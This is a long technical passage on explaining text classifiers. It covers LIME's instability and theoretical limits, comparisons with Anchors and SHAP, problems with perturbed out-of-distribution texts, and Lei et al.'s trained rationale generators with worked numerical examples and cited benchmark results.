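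Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the pages existed. SP-LIME worked better than LIME with randomly chosen messages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. With SP-LIME, workers removed an average of 200 words along each path from the first round to the last. They largely agreed on which words to remove, since at least half of them selected 174 of those words and all of them selected 68.

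This is the most practical of the 2016 results, but because every worker used some version of LIME, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement a simpler list of influential words would have achieved. The experiment also depends on people knowing which words should matter. That is easy for "Posting" but harder for lowercase "god", which Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that atheists write more often than Christians do. He called this pattern useful, but a careful worker might have deleted it.

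Ribeiro and colleagues used images to test whether explanations help people work out what a classifier is doing. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, but a second look is unlikely to explain all of such a large change.

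### Limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged

Explanations based on the presence or absence of parts of the input cannot describe some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. No single region is responsible, so highlighting regions cannot explain the label. For text, Ribeiro conceded in the Data Skeptic interview that a bar chart of words has trouble showing sequence. If a classifier treats "not good" differently from "good, not", a model based on which words are present cannot represent the difference.

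A linear model may also fit poorly even near the text, as it does for the toy review. Ribeiro and colleagues respond that LIME can measure this fit on the perturbed texts and report it to the user. The package reports R², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the linear model accounts for. For the four combinations in the toy review, R² is 0.50 with equal weights and 0.68 with the closeness weights, so a user should suspect that the explanation is missing something. But the user can't tell from R² what is missing, and a good fit shows only that the linear model matches the classifier on texts with deleted words, including ones like "I this movie" that nobody would write.

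Ribeiro et al. left the number of perturbed texts and the best value of K to future work. They believed that weighting by closeness made the method fairly robust to sampling noise. That belief has not held up well. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular despite documented instability across repeated runs, and *ABLE* (Lei, Kacker and Kuhn, 2026) lists instability and poor local fidelity as weaknesses of this type of explanation.

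Ribeiro and colleagues also do not recommend explaining a black box in every situation. In the workshop paper that discusses "This is not bad.", they write that some fields may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that using a black box there may be unacceptable or even illegal. They add that a directly readable model may be the better choice if it is as accurate as the black box, or if understanding it matters much more than accuracy.

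## How far a local model of a text can be trusted

LIME estimates its coefficients from randomly perturbed texts, so running it twice on the same review can produce different explanations. More samples reduce this variation, but they don't help if a linear model can't describe what the classifier does or if the classifier behaves oddly on texts with missing words.

### Two runs on the same text

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several messages from 20 Newsgroups. For one message about cryptography, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For a message in the atheism and Christianity task, different runs chose different words, many with no obvious connection to religion. The classifier and the text stayed the same, so the variation must come from LIME. The irrelevant words may not be errors in LIME's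 explanation, because a classifier trained on these messages can depend on words like "Posting".

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how explanations change with the number of perturbed texts used to produce them. For predictions by BERT and two related transformers, they compared explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 perturbed texts with those based on the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82 and 84 per cent on two datasets but only 71.5 per cent on IMDB reviews, a difference they attribute to longer texts needing more perturbations. Explanations became more stable as the number increased, but on IMDB, when fewer than about 4,000 perturbed texts were used, small changes in the number still produced very different explanations.

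Burger and colleagues argue that an earlier study, which used only 500 perturbed texts, greatly overestimated LIME's instability. A follow-up, *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), also warns that the design of earlier experiments may have made LIME look less stable than it is. The obvious remedy is therefore to use more samples, but it is hard to know in advance how many. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide when there are enough. In its example, which uses medical data instead of text, 100 runs of ordinary LIME consistently selected only three of the top five features.

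Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. For a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, the number of samples that guarantees an error below ε is, apart from constants and a logarithmic term,

d⁹ × e^(10 ÷ ν²) ÷ ε²

where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many samples. But for a review with 29 distinct words, the first two factors alone exceed 10⁸², so the theorem guarantees nothing for any number of texts that a computer could process. LIME does far better in practice. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficients varied wildly with 50 perturbed texts but stayed close to the predicted values with 5,000.

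Instability is worse for images, and Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explain why in *GLIME*. At the default kernel width for images, removing one region from an image with 20 lowers a sample's weight to about 10⁻⁷, and removing half lowers it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all samples then have almost no weight, and the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues instead draw most samples from close to the original image and weight them equally. Their explanations become stable with 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's are still unstable with more than 2,000. The problem affects the text version of LIME less, because a text that has lost half its words still has a weight of 0.50.

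Stability can also mean that similar texts get similar explanations. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) tests this by inserting the same word into several similar texts and comparing the word's scores. This is a less direct test of the explanation method, because the classifier may treat the word differently in each text.

### What the coefficients converge to

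With enough samples, the random variation disappears, but the coefficients still need interpreting. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out their values for simple classifiers. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Let α with index p be the average closeness weight of the perturbed texts, counting texts that lack any of p given words as 0. Their result implies that the coefficient of a word in the rule exceeds that of any other word by

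(αₚ − αₚ₊₁) ÷ (α₁ − α₂)

For a one-word rule, LIME gives that word a coefficient of exactly 1 and every other word a coefficient of 0, at any kernel width. With a very wide kernel and a long text, αₚ is about 1 ÷ (p + 1), so each word gets a coefficient of about 0.5 in a two-word rule and 0.3 in a three-word rule, while the other words stay close to 0. LIME therefore identifies the right words, but its coefficients can understate the effect of deleting one. Removing any word in the three-word rule would change the output from 1 to 0, even though each has a coefficient of only about 0.3.

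The explanation of a sum of two models is also the sum of their explanations, so the same values can be combined for more complicated rules. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's classifiers outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a formula, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, this is

"food" + "about" × "everything" − "food" × "about" × "everything"

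With a very wide kernel, the coefficient of "food" in a long review containing all three words is about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words each get about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Deleting "about" from this review would not change the classifier's output, because "food" is enough to produce it. The coefficient of "about" is positive because of perturbed texts in which "food" is missing too.

By the same arithmetic, the toy classifier's misleading zero for "good" isn't a sampling error, so using more perturbed texts would only give a more precise estimate of that zero.

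The kernel width can change the sign of a coefficient. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A user who sees only the default explanation can't know this. The problem doesn't affect every classifier, though. For the "food" rule, the words stayed in the same order at widths of 0.05 and 0.35.

A smaller neighbourhood makes LIME's explanation more local but noisier. Zhang and colleagues created numerical data in which a decision tree sorts the cases into six groups, each with its own rule for the label. With the default neighbourhood, LIME often picked the features that separate the groups instead of those that determine the label within a group. For one case, LIME found the right features when the neighbourhood was shrunk to a tenth of the default. For text, however, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the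 coefficients varied more between runs at a neighbourhood width of 0.05. Users who want a more local explanation therefore need more samples to keep it stable.

Mardaoui and Garreau's other main result concerns linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are common in a text but rare in other texts. Such a classifier multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. LIME's coefficient for a word is then approximately

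1.36 × the word's learned coefficient × its TF-IDF value in the original text

The factor is above 1 because the TF-IDF calculation rescales each text's vector to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The factor is the same for every word, so LIME's coefficients have the right signs and ranking. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a text with many distinct words, none of which dominates. The formula also worked well at the default kernel width, but it overestimated the coefficients at a width of 0.05.

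These guarantees do not cover the classifiers that people most want to explain. The theory leaves out the step in which LIME selects a few words, and it assumes that the classifier's only inputs are TF-IDF values, which rules out networks that use word order. Mardaoui and Garreau hope to extend the approximations to more complex models. For now, the clearest guarantee is for linear models, whose coefficients a user could read without LIME.

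### Words that matter and words that suffice

Two local methods can disagree about a text even if neither is mistaken. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, looks for a short rule instead of scoring every word. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of words that almost guarantees the prediction. To test a candidate, the method keeps its words, replaces each of the other words with a placeholder half the time, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. By default it must do so in at least 95 per cent of cases, and the user sees the shortest set that passes.

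Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, applied LIME and Anchors to a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives each a positive coefficient, with the largest for "good". Anchors returns only "good", which is enough to guarantee the label. LIME's coefficients reflect how each word affects the average output over many perturbed texts, so someone who wants to know whether "not" and "bad" play any part in the classifier's rule needs LIME.

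Anchors can explain the same classifier rule differently depending on how often a word appears in the text. Lopardo and Garreau tested it on a classifier that requires both "very" and "good". The anchor contained both words when "very" occurred four times in the review, but only "good" when they added a fifth "very". With four copies, the chance that at least one remains after the random replacement is 1 − 1/16, or 93.8 per cent, which is below the threshold. With five copies it is 96.9 per cent, so "good" alone passes. LIME avoids this because it deletes all copies of a word together.

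They also tested how well each method finds the words that contribute most to a logistic model's output. The overlap between the anchor and the same number of top words averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME did better and needed less computing time. But this test favours LIME, because an anchor is meant to be sufficient for the prediction, and a sufficient set of words need not include the ones that contribute most.

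### What Shapley weighting changes

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, replaces LIME's arbitrary kernel with one derived from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added to the text, taken over every order in which the words can be added one at a time. In the toy review, adding "not" before "good" has no effect, and adding it after "good" lowers the probability of positive from 0.9 to 0.1, so its Shapley value is −0.4. Adding "good" raises the probability by 0.4 if it comes before "not" and lowers it by 0.4 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.

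One version, KernelSHAP, obtains these values from the same kind of regression as LIME. As Tan and colleagues explain, it drops the penalty on large coefficients and gives a text with k of its d words left the weight

(d − 1) ÷ (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. For a ten-word text, the weight is 0.1 with nine words left, 0.0014 with five and 0.1 again with one. A nearly empty text counts as much as a nearly complete one, so the fit isn't local in LIME's sense.

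The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. For the toy review, the linear model gives 0.5 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.1, the correct probability, which LIME's linear models missed. SHAP also guarantees that if a change to the classifier increases a word's contribution in every combination with other words, the word's score will not fall. LIME's settings often violate one or both of these conditions. SHAP also doesn't require the user to choose a kernel width.

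The Shapley value of "good" is still 0, however, so SHAP hides the interaction between "not" and "good", as LIME can. Computing exact values also requires running the classifier on every combination of words. A text with 30 distinct words has more than a billion combinations, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling too. It also still runs the classifier on texts with words missing.

### Texts unlike the training data

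Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to deleting words because the classifier has learned nothing about the texts that remain. Its outputs for them depend heavily on accidents such as the random starting values used in training, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. The usual objection is that the strangeness of the remaining text may itself change the output. Hase, Xie and Bansal do not find this entirely convincing, because for a particular trained classifier, removing the words certainly changed the output.

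They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the method replaces the input's only word with a mask, a symbol that stands for a missing word. The training data for this task never included the mask, so the classifier's output for it is largely arbitrary, yet every explanation depends on that output.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related transformer, on sentence pairs and on film review sentences, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random, and measured how much accuracy fell. They treated a smaller drop as a sign that the altered texts were more like the ones the classifier was trained on.

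The two best methods were inserting the mask and blocking the network's attention to the removed words. Deleting words, as LIME normally does, was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on review sentences. Replacing word vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask for BERT on the same data. The worst results often came from averaging the predictions over likely replacement words, which was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. This is surprising, because the replacements should make the texts look more natural, but the new words may have introduced misleading evidence of their own.

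A more effective remedy is to also train the classifier on texts with missing words. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but most of its words removed. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average.

The change in training also affected the scores of the explanations. These are comprehensiveness scores, in percentage points, for BERT models:

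| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, trained with missing words | Anchors, ordinary training | Anchors, trained with missing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 20.8 | 11.9 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 14.6 |

Higher is better, so both methods score worse on every dataset. Hase and colleagues argue that the ordinary classifier's better scores are partly an artefact. They say it has never seen texts with words deleted, which makes it easier to find deletions that drive its confidence to an extreme. The comparison can't separate this effect from other differences between the two classifiers, but it shows that a comprehensiveness score depends on how the classifier handles damaged text as well as on the quality of the explanation.

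Someone who can only send texts to a classifier and see the outputs cannot use this remedy, and explanations of a retrained copy would describe the copy rather than the original classifier. Artificial texts also create a security problem, because a dishonest developer can build a classifier that appears harmless when tested with methods that rely on them.

### Neighbours written by language models

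Recent work tries to give the classifier more realistic texts without retraining it. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write the neighbouring texts. These can contain words that the original lacks, and the method ensures that they cover all the categories. *Improving local interpretable classifier explanations exploiting self-generated semantic features* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Nisticò, 2025) instead varies features of meaning that the method learns.

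Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so a regression cannot isolate the change that affected the prediction. Their method keeps some words of the original and has a language model fill the gaps between them. It produces 20 texts for each explanation, half meant to preserve the predicted label and half meant to change it.

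Replacing words with a language model's suggestions keeps the texts fluent, but it changes what a coefficient means. LIME's coefficients depend on what the classifier does without a word, while these depend on which word the language model puts in its place. In "service not good", the language model might replace "not" with "hardly", which preserves the label and makes "not" look unimportant, or with "very", which changes the label and makes "not" look decisive.

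Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets. They measured how often a word that human annotators had marked received a higher score than an unmarked word, so that 0.5 is the result expected by chance:

| Dataset | LIME | LLiMe | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences | 0.510 | 0.439 | 0.681 |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.480 | 0.627 |
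| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.391 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues say that LIME fails on ungrammatical sentences because the broken texts it generates provide no signal. But without any signal, LIME should score about 0.5. It scored 0.255, which means it usually ranked the marked words below the others, and a lack of signal doesn't explain that.

The test also measures plausibility, although the paper describes the results as better fidelity. The method may even favour agreement with the annotators, because it tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model makes its own predictions about which words would change the label.

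Twenty texts are also too few to determine a separate coefficient for every word in a text with more than about 20 distinct words, unless a penalty on the coefficients makes up for the missing information. With so few texts, however, each explanation needs only one call to the language model. Mihaila and colleagues have tried the method only on short texts and leave open how well it would work on longer documents.

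## Lei et al.: training a classifier to select its own evidence

LIME estimates how a finished classifier responds to altered texts, and the classifier may behave oddly on them. Lei and colleagues avoided this by building word selection into the classifier. One network, the generator, selects a few words as the rationale, and another, the predictor (the paper's "encoder"), makes the prediction from those words alone. The predictor learns from such selections throughout training, so a text with most of its words missing is ordinary input for it.

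The method can't explain an existing classifier, because it produces a new one that comes with its own rationales.

Lei and colleagues used no human rationales in training. The two networks learn only from texts, their correct ratings, and a penalty on selections that are long or broken up.

### How the generator selects words

The generator reads the whole text with a bidirectional recurrent network, much like the context encoder in Yang and colleagues' network, and computes a hidden state h for each word. It then turns each hidden state into a probability:

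probability of selecting the word = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The generator draws a 1 or a 0 for each word according to these probabilities, producing a list called a mask. For "service not good", the mask (0, 1, 1) selects "not" and "good".

In the independent version of the generator, the draws do not affect one another. If the probabilities for the three words are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the mask (0, 1, 1) has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The generator computes the probabilities from hidden states, so they still reflect context. But the chance of selecting "good" is the same whether or not the generator has just selected "not".

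The dependent version of the generator has an extra recurrent state that tracks the choices so far, and each new probability depends on this state. It can learn to select both "not" and "good" or neither. An independent generator that gave each word a probability of 0.5 would select exactly one of them half of the time.

The predictor runs its own recurrent network over the word vectors of the selected words, without receiving the generator's hidden states. This is the main difference from attention, which averages hidden states that already contain context. If the generator selects only "good", the predictor gets the same vector for "good" as in any other review. However, the generator processes the whole text, so it might still pass its own classification to the predictor through its choice of words.

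### What a selection costs

Training minimises a cost with three parts:

cost = squared error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected neighbours)

The squared error is the squared difference between the predictor's output and the correct answer. Lei and colleagues predicted ratings scaled between 0 and 1, so the output is a number rather than a category. The λ₁ term favours short rationales, and the λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

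For the toy review "service not good", the probability of positive can serve as the rating, with a correct answer of 0. Suppose that the predictor is fixed and behaves like the toy classifier, that λ₁ is 0.05 and that λ₂ is 0.02. There are eight possible selections:

| Selected words | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {not, good} | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
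| full text | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| {service} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| {not} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| {service, not} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| {good} | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| {service, good} | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The selection {not, good} gives the lowest value of the training objective and is also the best rationale by sufficiency. Selecting "good" alone gives a very high value because the predictor then classifies the review as positive.

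The result depends on λ₁. If λ₁ is 0.2, the objective is 0.43 for {not, good} and lowest, at 0.25, for selecting nothing. With λ₂ at 0.02, {not, good} has the lowest objective only while λ₁ is between 0.02 and 0.11. Below that range the generator should select the whole review, and above it nothing. The length of a rationale therefore depends on the penalty the developer chose as well as on how much evidence the prediction needs.

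The training objective also has no penalty for leaving evidence out. If a review contains two remarks that are each enough for an accurate prediction, the rationale that minimizes the objective contains only one of them. In DeYoung and colleagues' terms, the objective rewards sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.

### Learning from sampled masks

A network normally learns by computing how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusting the parameters to lower it. This does not work directly for the generator, because slightly raising the probability of selecting "not" usually leaves the mask, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

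Lei and colleagues therefore minimise the expected cost, which is the average cost over all masks z, weighted by their probabilities p(z). This average changes smoothly with the generator's parameters, but a normal text has too many masks to compute it exactly. The beer reviews in their main experiment average 145 words, and a review of that length has more than 10⁴³ possible masks.

They get around this by rewriting the derivative as an average that they can estimate from samples. For one generator parameter θ:

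1. The expected cost is the sum of p(z) × cost(z) over all masks.
2. For a fixed mask, the cost does not depend on θ, so the derivative is the sum of cost(z) × ∂p(z)/∂θ.
3. The derivative of log p(z) is ∂p(z)/∂θ divided by p(z), so ∂p(z)/∂θ = p(z) × ∂log p(z)/∂θ.
4. Substituting this gives the sum of p(z) × cost(z) × ∂log p(z)/∂θ.

The last expression is the average of cost(z) × ∂log p(z)/∂θ over masks drawn from the generator, so averaging this product over a few sampled masks gives an estimate of it. This technique, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning. The predictor is easier to train because, for any given mask, the cost is an ordinary differentiable function of the predictor's parameters.

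The gradient estimate is right on average, but an estimate from a single sample can be badly wrong. Suppose an independent generator starts with a probability of 0.5 for each word of the toy review, and let θ be the score for "not" before the sigmoid. Then ∂log p(z)/∂θ is 0.5 if the mask includes "not" and −0.5 if it doesn't. The gradient estimate averages −0.0875 over the eight masks, so raising θ lowers the expected cost, and the generator should select "not" more often.

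Suppose that training draws the mask {not, good}. The estimate is 0.13 × 0.5, or +0.065, which makes "not" less likely to be selected even though this is the best mask. The same happens with every mask that includes "not", because the cost is always positive. It takes many samples to recover the correct direction, because masks without "not" have higher costs and so give larger estimates of the opposite sign. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.24, almost three times the size of the derivative.

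*Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) describes a common remedy, subtracting a baseline from the cost. If the baseline is the average cost of the eight masks, 0.425, the estimate for {not, good} becomes (0.13 − 0.425) × 0.5, or −0.15, which has the right sign. The average over all masks stays at −0.0875, and the standard deviation halves to 0.12. Lei et al. suggested such techniques as a possible addition.

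Long texts make the problem worse. A mask for a 145-word review gets a single loss that depends on all 145 choices, and the estimate does not separate a useful word from the useless ones the generator happened to select with it. Wu attributes the high variance to the huge number of possible selections and the lack of feedback on intermediate steps.

Whether selecting a word helps also depends on which other words the generator selects. In the toy review, the derivative of the cost function for "good" is positive at the start, so even training with exact gradients would first make "good" less likely. Selecting "good" lowers the expected cost only once the generator selects "not" more than three quarters of the time. Training can get stuck at selecting nothing for the same reason, because adding any one word to an empty selection raises the cost, and only adding "not" and "good" together lowers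 it.

The predictor is learning at the same time. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, describe how it may adapt too quickly to an untrained generator's random selections, and the pair can then settle on a poor solution.

### How unstable the training is

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained the 2016 model with BERT and similar transformers in both parts. It tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they forced it to keep a fixed share of the words during testing. On SST, a dataset of positive and negative sentences, its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds when it kept the highest-scoring 20 per cent of the words. An ordinary classifier given the full text scored about 0.90.

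Jain and colleagues searched over 20 settings of λ₁ and λ₂ to get these results, and had to repeat the search when they wanted rationales of a different length. They prefer to train the selecting and predicting parts separately.

Guerreiro and Martins (*SPECTRA*, 2021) also found large differences between runs. With 20 per cent of the words in IMDB reviews, the F1 score of the 2016 model ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 over five seeds. Subtracting a baseline did not solve the problem in practice. It raised the average F1 score from 0.76 to 0.78 on SST, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.82 on IMDB and from 0.66 to 0.56 on hotel reviews.

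A user who trains the model twice may therefore get two classifiers of very different quality. This instability differs from LIME's, where the classifier stays the same and only the explanation changes.

### Differentiable masks

Later versions replace the all-or-nothing draw with a mask that has useful derivatives. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, multiply each word vector by a mask value that is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also be in between. They compute the value as follows:

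1. The generator gives each word two positive numbers, a and b.
2. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1.
3. It computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which is also between 0 and 1.
4. It stretches the range slightly, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, so that t = 1.2k − 0.1.
5. It replaces any t below 0 with 0 and any t above 1 with 1.

If a and b are both 1, k is equal to u. A draw of 0.05 then gives t = −0.04 and a mask value of 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.5, and a draw of 0.95 gives t = 1.04 and a mask value of 1. Other values of a and b make the extremes more likely. If both are 0.5, about 16 per cent of the mask values are exactly 0 and 21 per cent are exactly 1.

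The method still draws u at random, but u does not depend on the generator. For a given u, a small change in a or b changes the mask value smoothly unless it is stuck at 0 or 1. The predictor's output changes with the mask, so training can compute an ordinary derivative for each word, which shows whether more or less of that word would have reduced the loss. Wu explains that differentiating through the loss is more informative than REINFORCE, which uses only the total loss, and usually gives estimates with lower variance.

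Bastings and colleagues also let the developer specify the share of words to select, and training adjusts the penalty until the model selects that share. When they tried this with Lei et al.'s sampled masks, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word. On SST with five categories instead of two, their own model was 45.8 per cent accurate using about 40 per cent of the text. Lei et al.'s model reached 42.2 per cent, and a network given the full text reached 47.4 per cent.

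Fractional mask values make the rationale harder to interpret. If a word has a mask value of 0.3, the predictor receives the word's usual vector multiplied by 0.3, which may still be enough to identify the word. Bastings and colleagues therefore count every word with a value above 0 as selected.

Guerreiro and Martins removed the random draws. Their generator scores the words, and a further step finds the mask that best fits the scores within a fixed word limit, with a bonus for selecting adjacent words. The calculation has exact derivatives and always gives the same mask for the same scores. On IMDB, all five runs had F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.90.

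### The beer reviews

The main experiment in Lei et al. (2016) used about 1.5 million reviews from BeerAdvocate. Reviewers give each beer 0 to 5 stars for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression. A rationale for the smell rating should come from the part of the review about smell, so the rationales are easier to check than in most tasks.

However, the ratings are closely related, with an average correlation of 63.5 per cent between pairs, because people who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste. A model could predict the smell rating quite well from a remark about taste, so training would do little to make it select the sentence about smell.

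Lei and colleagues chose training reviews in which the ratings differed more from one another. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four, then picked the reviews with the largest errors. They stopped when adding more reviews would have sharply increased the correlation between ratings. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50 per cent.

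They trained a separate model for each of the other three aspects and tested the rationales on 994 reviews. For these reviews, annotators had marked which aspects each sentence describes. Precision is the percentage of selected words that come from a sentence about the right aspect. The comparison includes an SVM that picks the words and word pairs with the largest learned weights, and an attention network from which they took the words with the most attention. All the methods selected 13 or 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for smell and palate:

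| Method | Appearance (%) | Smell (%) | Palate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator, independent selection | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Generator, dependent selection | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Differentiable mask (Bastings and colleagues) | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The dependent generator beat attention by about 15 points on appearance and palate and by 7 on smell. It was only slightly better than the independent generator, but it learned faster. Both generators' precision started low and rose after a few passes through the training data. Bastings and colleagues reimplemented the 2016 model and got 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5 per cent, so the result does not depend on one team's code.

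The rationales also preserved most of the accuracy. A network given the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087, or a typical error of about half a star. When Lei and colleagues trained their model to predict all the ratings at once, its error was nearly as low using only a small part of the text.

Given how the training reviews were chosen, these figures show that the generator finds the right sentences when training strongly rewards it for doing so. Most datasets contain accidental patterns that nobody removes in advance, such as the "Posting" headers in the newsgroup messages. A generator trained on those messages would be rewarded for selecting "Posting", because the word is short and predicts the label.

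Later tests on beer reviews also show that a single run can be very unrepresentative. Guerreiro and Martins measured agreement with the annotations by F1 score instead of precision. Over five seeds, the differentiable mask of 2019 averaged 0.37 but ranged from 0 to 0.90, partly because some runs selected nothing. Their own method averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. On hotel reviews, the 2019 mask scored higher, averaging 0.52 compared with 0.37 for their method.

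Lei and colleagues also trained their model to find similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum, using only selected words from each question. On a scale where 100 means every similar question ranks above every other candidate, the best rationales scored 55.6 on the test set, compared with 53.0 for the full question bodies and 60.0 for the titles.

### What the precision score measures

A precision of 96.3 per cent for appearance means that almost all the selected words come from sentences that annotators labelled as being about appearance. The annotators labelled whole sentences by subject and did not mark the words that justify the rating, so in the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", selecting "a" counts as much as selecting "pleasant". The score also does not fall when the generator leaves out relevant words. It is therefore a fairly coarse measure of plausibility.

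The prediction depends only on the selected words, because the predictor receives nothing else. This follows from the design, so it can be established without annotations, and it would still be true if the generator selected only commas and the precision were 0. The attention network has a precision of 88.4 per cent for smell, but its prediction uses the hidden states of every word in the review.

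Jain and colleagues tested plausibility more directly by asking people to classify texts from the rationales alone. People identified the sentiment of 88 per cent of film reviews from unbroken passages selected by the 2016 model. But they managed 84 per cent with randomly chosen passages of the same length, so most passages in a film review evidently reveal its sentiment. When judging whether an answer to a question was correct, people were right 57 per cent of the time with the model's passages and 65 per cent with random ones.

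Brinner and Zarrieß scored a model of the 2016 type for agreement with people and for faithfulness. On film reviews, its F1 score for agreement with the words that annotators marked was 0.51, compared with 0.31 for random scores. Its comprehensiveness score was only 0.21, slightly below the 0.24 for random scores. Removing the generator's highest-rated words therefore changed the prediction little, probably because the reviews contained other evidence that the predictor could use. This is consistent with an objective that never rewards the generator for finding all the evidence. Nor does it contradict the guarantee, which concerns only the words that the predictor received.

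The model was also less accurate than an ordinary classifier, with an F1 score of 0.930 against 0.965. Brinner and Zarrieß avoid this loss by training one network to classify the full text and to produce a differentiable mask for each category. They use the masked texts to train the mask but not the classification. Their network scored 0.975 for classification and 0.85 for comprehensiveness. They argue that its rationales explain the prediction instead of determining it. But because the prediction comes from the full text, the design no longer guarantees that the unselected words had no effect.

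## Whether the selected words are the reason for the prediction

Lei et al.'s design guarantees that the predictor receives only the selected words, so changing an unselected word cannot change the prediction unless it changes the selection. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this "certification of exclusion" and take it to mean that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction.

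In Lei et al. (2016), the predictor's output depends only on the selected words, but the output of the model as a whole can depend on other words, because the generator reads the full text. Suppose the generator selects "service" from "service not good" and "good" from "service very good", and the predictor labels "service" negative and "good" positive. Replacing "not" with "very" then reverses the prediction, even though neither word is selected.

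### How a selection can carry the answer

In the toy example, {not, good} had the lowest loss, 0.13, because the predictor was fixed. In real training, the predictor adapts to whatever the generator selects. If it learns that "service" alone means negative, it outputs 0 for {service}, and the squared error is 0. The loss is then 0.05 for one word plus 0.02 for one switch, or 0.07, so the useless rationale has a lower loss than {not, good}. If the predictor learns that an empty selection means negative, selecting nothing gives a loss of 0.

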